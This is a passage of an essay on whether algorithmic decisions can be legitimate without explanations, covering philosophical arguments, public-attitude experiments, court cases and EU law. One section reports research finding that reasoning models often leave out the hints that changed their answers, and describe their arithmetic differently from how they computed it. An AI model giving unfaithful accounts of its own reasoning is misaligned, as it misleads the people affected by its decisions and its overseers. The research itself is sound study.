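A common objection is that accuracy matters more than explanation, since most patients would choose a treatment that works over one that doctors can explain. Lazar replies that clinical trials can verify the treatment, and that patients usually have grounds to trust doctors, whose interests match theirs. A bank, by contrast, rarely learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, and its interests often conflict with theirs.

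### The double standard

In 2019 John Zerilli and co-authors asked whether people expect more transparency from machines than from one another. They argued that human decisions are often opaque too, and that a machine's decisions need only the kind of justification people give each other, in terms of goals and reasons. Crawford is vulnerable to this objection because he admits that judges may invent their reasons after deciding.

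Lazar answers that a court or agency can show what procedure it followed and what evidence it used without knowing anyone's private motives, and that users of algorithms could do the same. This removes the double standard, but it doesn't help Crawford show that an inscrutable model is worse than a judge.

He could do that by looking at what happens after the decision. When a judge rules that a contract is void because one party lied, other courts may have to treat the next such contract the same way or explain the difference. If an official writes the same sentence to defend a model's output, the model will handle the next contract as it would have anyway. The official could overrule the model whenever it departs from the stated reason, but then the official is making the decisions and the model's output is only advice. So writing an opinion for a machine's output is not enough to make it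 equivalent to a judge's ruling. This reply works well for courts but is weaker for banks, where a loan officer's refusal letter never set a precedent either.

Crawford also has some reason to be stricter with machines because they operate at a larger scale. A prejudiced judge affects one courtroom, but the head of a company that sells risk scores can, as Lazar points out, influence bail decisions across dozens of jurisdictions.

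### Whether opacity is wrong in itself

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, objects to Danaher's argument, and the objection applies to Crawford's too. Volkov says opacity makes power illegitimate only by leading to violations of the public's rights and of obligations to the public. A minister who conceals his reasons may be breaching a duty to account for himself, but an algorithm doesn't seem to have duties in the relevant sense. Volkov concludes that standards made for human rulers apply less strongly to algorithms, and that critics of algocracy need new arguments.

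In most of Crawford's examples, however, the algorithm isn't the ruler, and the engineers and companies behind it still have duties when they use software. Volkov's objection is a bigger problem where Crawford writes as if a self-taught program governed on its own.

Crawford could also argue that opacity does direct harm. *The Impoverished Publicness of Algorithmic Decision Making* argues that when a model makes public decisions, its results can't properly become part of the shared practices through which a community gives effect to its public interests, because people can't follow how the model gets from inputs to outputs. A judge's opinion can become part of those practices, since lawyers and later courts go on arguing about it. But the article accepts that privatisation arguably does similar damage, so algorithms are not a special case.

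### Secrecy by choice

Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that people worry too much about inscrutability and should worry more about deliberate secrecy. A principal-agent problem arises when someone acts for others but has different interests and knows more than they do. Here the public is the principal, and its agents are the agencies and companies that make important decisions about people. Even when nobody can trace a model's computation, the model's owner can disclose what it is for, what data it was trained on and how often it makes mistakes. Designers also choose how opaque a system will be, and a more explainable one often performs nearly as well. A company that calls its model inscrutable may therefore be withholding information it could easily disclose.

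Their work suggests that Crawford gave too much away when he accepted that Google must hide its ranking methods to stop people gaming them. Cofone and Strandburg argue that disclosure creates a serious risk of gaming only under four conditions:

- The system relies on an imperfect stand-in for what its owner really wants to know.
- The disclosure concerns something people can change.
- Changing it is worth the cost to them.
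- The change improves their result without making them any more deserving.

An applicant who pays off debt after seeing the scorecard has become a safer borrower, so she isn't gaming it. Someone who delays other loan applications until after the decision might be gaming it. The lender therefore has a better case for not telling applicants how it scores recent applications than for not telling them how it scores debt, and it could still explain both to a regulator.

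Cofone and Strandburg propose that regulators start with error rates, which reveal no trade secrets. If a lender wrongly refused one group much more often than another, it would have to justify the difference or disclose more.

Crawford could accept nearly all of this and still fairly object that error rates help a regulator judge a system but don't help a refused applicant contest the decision. A lender with an excellent record will still turn down some people who would have repaid. Cofone and Strandburg weaken his claim that inscrutability is the more fundamental problem, but not his claim that people deserve reasons.

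### Whether a private company needs legitimacy

One could reply that a bank is not a government. A shop doesn't have to justify its prices to the public, and unhappy customers can go elsewhere.

Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, partly agree. They think a company that sets loan terms under laws passed by a legitimate government may already have all the legitimacy it needs. Its legitimacy comes into question again when automation changes who holds the power or what they can do with it, for example when an outside vendor starts making choices that amount to policy. On this view, a bank has little to prove when it uses its own simple scorecard, but may have much more to prove if it hands its refusals to a vendor's model.

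In *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, Binns (2018) gives two reasons for not leaving accountability to existing law. Legislators can't foresee everything a system may become, and having to account for a system forces its owner to spell out its goals. Cofone and Strandburg instead rely on existing law, arguing that anti-discrimination and consumer protection rules make private lenders agents of the public for certain purposes. Those rules are a secure basis for a duty to give reasons only while they remain in force, and Crawford needs a duty that would survive their repeal.

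Companies can also say that their users agreed to the terms. Stone and Mittelstadt answer that consent must be informed and voluntary. It may be both for minor services, but it isn't voluntary for a borrower if every available lender uses automated scoring. Lazar adds that the data one person agrees to share lets companies draw conclusions about others who never agreed to anything.

Crawford's case is strongest for the platform firms. In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, Lazar (2024) describes them as intermediaries that reshape the relationships they mediate. He holds that their governing power must serve justified ends, follow legitimate procedures and be held with proper authority. Explanations can help people check whether a firm meets these conditions, but they can't give it the authority. Stone and Mittelstadt make a similar point with the example of someone who would manage a friend's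 money better than the friend does but still has no right to take it over.

Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions about posts and publishes reasoned opinions, much like the judge Crawford admires. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, says that bodies like this can help legitimate how a company moderates speech, but not its power to do so. So even if Crawford is right that legitimate power requires reasons, a platform could give a good reason for every deletion and still have no right to make the rules.

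## Evidence from experiments, agencies and courts

In experiments with thousands of people, researchers have tested versions of Crawford's prediction that people will withhold trust from decisions nobody can explain. Unlike surveys, court records show what officials said when lawyers made them account for their software.

### What people accept

Most of these experiments use vignettes, short invented cases whose details vary at random, so researchers can see how much each detail changes people's ratings. Martin and Waldman (2022), in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, ran nine online surveys in the United States, each with 384 to 538 people. Participants read about programs that companies used for tasks such as hiring and paying insurance claims. They then used a slider from −100 to 100 to show how much they agreed that the decision was legitimate.

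When the vignette gave only the type of decision and its result, a bad result lowered the rating by 44 points. In the last survey, which added other details, a bad result lowered the rating by 27 points and using the person's race lowered it by 40. The chance to appeal to a review board added only 8 points compared with a bare notice that a program had decided. An impact assessment rated slightly lower than the notice.

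Waldman and Martin also studied public bodies. In *Governing algorithmic decisions*, they had 294 people rate programs that decided matters from pothole repairs to parole, and 305 others rate the same decisions made by humans. Programs that ran without notice or oversight averaged −26, but those with a professional overseeing them averaged 9. Human decisions averaged −9, but the vignettes didn't mention anyone overseeing the humans, so the comparison favors the programs. Programs that were wrong a tenth of the time averaged 18, and those that were wrong half the time averaged −26.

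Neither study varied whether people were given reasons for a decision, which is what Crawford cares about most. Henning and Langenbach (2024) did vary this in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, with 4,250 participants chosen to match the German population by age, gender and education. Everyone read three letters from public authorities, including one refusing a mother a bilingual daycare place. Some participants read letters signed by an official, and others read letters saying that the decision was fully automated.

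The daycare letter came in five versions. One gave no reason, and another said only that the authority had followed "the applicable regulations". A third described the general criteria. The last two added details of the mother's own case. One said that the centres she had named were full, and the other that she could have had a place if she had considered centres further away.

Across the three letters, participants who got no reason rated the automated decisions 0.58 points less fair than the human ones on a seven-point scale. Explaining what had caused the refusal raised the rating by about 0.8 points for human decisions and 1.2 for automated ones, narrowing the gap to about 0.2. An automated decision with a specific reason therefore scored roughly 0.6 points higher than an official's unexplained one. This is good evidence for Crawford's view that people want reasons, but it suggests they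 object more to getting no reason than to having a machine decide.

The sentence about applicable regulations is awkward for Crawford's argument, though, because it raised the ratings by 0.3 points for automated decisions and 0.4 for human ones without telling the reader anything. In *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2025), Dutch researchers found a similar effect when they tested a mock police recommendation system on 717 people. Every kind of explanation they tried increased trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation.

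The finding that explanations build trust has held up fairly well. Grimmelikhuijsen reported it in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, using the cases of a refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud. FORRT, a project that catalogues replications, records a 2025 repeat of the study as "mixed". The repeat confirmed that explanations raise trust but, unlike the original, found that access to the system's workings also matters.

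People are warier of machines in court. In two experiments on sentencing, bail and arbitration with 7,651 participants, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026, *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*) found that people saw machine judging as less fair than human judging. The gap narrowed when a human judge consulted the algorithm but made the final decision. But *Public Perceptions of Judges' Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making* found that people saw judges as more legitimate when they relied on their own expertise than when they used AI. Black participants gave higher legitimacy ratings than white and Hispanic participants, possibly because they had less faith in judges' unaided discretion.

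All of these participants judged strangers' cases, usually in a few minutes, and someone who has lost a benefit may be much harder to satisfy. Better experiments also wouldn't show whether public acceptance makes a practice legitimate. Stone and Mittelstadt complain that researchers often confuse legitimacy with acceptance, and Martin and Waldman say that their ratings don't make any practice legitimate. Abiri deliberately defines legitimacy as public recognition of power as rightful, so the ratings bear directly on his question. Crawford can't easily adopt that definition, because it would mean that the authority in the German experiment made its refusals more rightful by adding a sentence with no information in it.

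### Models that explain themselves

In his 2019 essay, Crawford assumes that a machine's decision comes without an explanation. That assumption is out of date, because language models can produce fluent reasons for almost any answer. A bank or an agency could now attach a specific, well-written reason to every refusal at almost no cost. The German results suggest that people would find these refusals fairer, but the reasons might not be true.

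Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested this on two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers asked each model multiple-choice questions, first plainly and then with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, so the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1's 39 percent. Claude's reasoning was longer on average when it omitted the hint than when it mentioned it, so the omissions were not a way to save space.

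Another Anthropic study from 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found the mismatch in simple arithmetic. Researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, and found that one set of internal features estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When they asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method children learn at school, adding the units and carrying the one.

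Both experiments used models that are now old, and the rates in the first varied with the kind of hint. Researchers therefore can't use these results to estimate how often today's systems leave things out, and still have to check case by case.

The arithmetic example looks a lot like the human confabulation that Crawford concedes, except that a model's explanation doesn't bind it in later cases as a judge's opinion can. In the hint experiment, the reasoning often left out the hint that changed the answer, so someone who read only the reasoning would have disputed the wrong thing. A false reason like this may be worse for a loan applicant than no reason. If a lender cites her debts when it rejected her because of her postcode, she could spend a year paying them off without improving her chances.

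### A lawsuit over home care in Arkansas

American agencies have a legal duty to give reasons for their decisions, a duty that private companies mostly lack. Constitutional due process requires that someone who loses a benefit get a notice clear enough to let them challenge the loss. Administrative procedure laws generally require agencies to announce new rules and take comments on them, and courts can strike down decisions that are arbitrary or capricious. In *The Automated Administrative State*, Calo and Citron (2021) describe what happened to these duties when agencies handed decisions to software.

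Their main case comes from Arkansas, where Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, pays for some disabled people to have care at home. Until 2016 nurses visited these people and decided how many hours they needed, up to 56 a week. The state then brought in an algorithm that sorted people into tiers. InterRAI, a non-profit coalition, supplied the algorithm, and a software vendor turned the tiers into hours. Administrators said that computers would be cheaper than nurses and would be impartial. At the start of his essay, Crawford describes the same old liberal hope that impartial rules can replace discretion.

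Kevin De Liban, a legal aid lawyer, sued on behalf of people whose care had fallen by an average of 43 percent. The system had recorded an amputee as having no foot problems because the foot was missing. It gave someone with quadriplegia, dementia and schizophrenia the same hours of care as someone with quadriplegia alone. Some severely disabled people were left alone for hours, unable to get food or medicine or reach a toilet.

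Agency officials admitted that they didn't know how the system worked. In court, De Liban asked the algorithm's author, Brant Fries, to work through the case of one plaintiff, Ethel Jacobs, by hand. Fries found that the system had made a mistake, which nobody at the agency had noticed, and he conceded that there were probably others. The federal judge barred the state from automating home-care decisions until it could explain them.

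The agency kept using the algorithm, so De Liban sued again, this time in a state court. In May 2018 a judge ordered the agency to stop, because it had never told the public during rulemaking that software would replace human decision-makers. The agency responded with an "emergency" rule that would have let it continue. The judge blocked that rule too, calling it "deliberate and calculated disobedience".

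Much of this fits Crawford's account of authorless control, since officials and vendors blamed each other. In a similar case in Idaho, a lawyer recalled that "everybody pointed a finger at somebody else". But the Arkansas algorithm could be understood. Its code ran to 17 pages, and De Liban worked out how it behaved by comparing the code and the assessment handbook with the cases of more than 150 people who had asked him for help. The state could have done the same before it cut anyone's care. The case supports Crawford's complaint that automation lets power escape scrutiny, but gives little support to his deeper claim that nobody can explain the machines.

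The same is true of the other cases Calo and Citron describe. Idaho refused to explain its cuts, claiming that the formula was a trade secret. A Houston school district dismissed teachers based partly on scores that a private company calculated by a secret method. The judge said the government may use blunt tools, even ones that are right only a little more than half the time, but he held that the district had denied the teachers due process because they had no way to check their scores. He cared more about whether people could contest a mistake than about accuracy, which mattered a great deal to the vignette participants.

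### What automation does to an agency's case for itself

Calo and Citron's argument extends beyond due process. They argue that legislatures delegate power to agencies because a complicated world needs experts who can use judgment and adapt when circumstances change. If an agency's staff can't explain or correct their own system, the agency has lost the qualities that justified its power. Hiring a human contractor doesn't have this effect, they argue, since a contractor can still be an expert and give reasons.

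Hamburger thinks agencies should never have had such power. Calo and Citron think agencies can deserve it, and want them to adopt only technology that strengthens their expertise. Their argument also exposes a weakness in Crawford's comparison of algorithms with agencies. In Arkansas, the nurses who visited patients and set their hours of care were part of the administrative state, and so was the software that replaced them, but only the nurses could have told patients why they got the hours they did. Crawford treats the two as the same kind of rule, so he misses that Arkansas could no longer explain these decisions to patients once it switched to software.

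The evidence for a general crisis is weaker than the argument for it. As the two authors say, we know of these cases because people sued, so they are probably among the worst, although many more may never have reached a court. The judges' orders also show that agencies were still answerable to the courts.

Arkansas was held accountable by Bovens's definition, since a court questioned its witnesses and imposed consequences. But that took two lawsuits and hundreds of hours of legal work, while the people affected went without care. Michigan's case was worse. Its unemployment agency used software to accuse at least 34,000 people of fraud, and seized wages and tax refunds before they could contest the accusation. The agency later reviewed the cases and reversed 64 percent of them, but by then some people had gone bankrupt or lost their homes. It seems fairer to call this late accountability than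 unaccountable rule, though the distinction may matter little to someone who has lost a house.

### Canada's readable model

Canada tried to prevent such failures. Its immigration department uses a program to sort temporary visa applications from abroad, and has published an impact assessment and an outside review of it. In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) compared these documents with what applicants wrote on Reddit.

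On paper, the system meets many of Crawford's demands. It uses a decision tree, a model that people can read as a series of questions. The outside reviewers suggested trying more complex methods, including neural networks, but the department kept the tree because it was easier to explain. The program can find applicants eligible, but only officers can refuse them. Officers don't see the program's analysis, so it shouldn't sway them.

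Applicants were still baffled. One post described a man who wanted to change planes in Canada, with a layover of about four hours, and reported having 1,500 Canadian dollars for the stop. An officer refused him because his finances were "insufficient to support the stated purpose of travel". The friend who posted the letter asked how much would have been enough. Others shared their bank balances and waiting times, trying to infer rules that nobody had told them.

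Das and colleagues conclude that the department's transparency serves auditors better than applicants. Their evidence is limited, since Reddit users aren't typical applicants and only about 5 percent of the 3,227 posts concerned these visas. It also can't show that the program caused anyone's confusion. The refusal letter suggests that it didn't, because a human officer had made that decision. The letter gave a reason, but it was so generic that it was little better than the German sentence about applicable regulations. A readable model and a human decision-maker were not enough to give this applicant an explanation he could use.

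### The European right to an explanation

European law gives individuals a more direct claim to an explanation. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing ten euros a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk in an automated check. She asked how the agency had reached that result, and the dispute went to the EU's Court of Justice as case C-203/22.

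The court ruled in February 2025 that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data. She had to be able to understand the explanation, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would do. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. If the agency claimed a trade secret, it had to show the information to a regulator or a court, which would weigh the agency's interests against hers, so a flat refusal like Idaho's would not have been allowed.

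The ruling goes further than the American rule on credit refusals, which requires the principal reasons but no account of the procedure. It also partly answers Crawford, because a company can find out how different data would change a result by running its model again, even if nobody understands the computation. Inscrutability is therefore not a complete excuse. A plausible story from a language model wouldn't satisfy the ruling either, since the explanation has to describe what the company actually did. But the ruling gives the woman no say in the agency's standards.

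The ruling concerns the General Data Protection Regulation, whose protections here apply mainly to fully automated decisions. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers significant decisions that people make based on a high-risk system's output. A person who believes such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The high-risk category includes many systems for credit scoring, public benefits and visas.

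This right was due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that took effect that July, described in The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), postponed the duties for high-risk systems in these areas until December 2027. The right to an explanation is in a different chapter of the Act from those duties, so lawyers could argue that it already applies. But it depends on the high-risk category and will probably have little effect before the end of 2027. Even then, the right might not cover a visa system built like Canada's, because an officer who never sees the program's output can hardly base a refusal on it.
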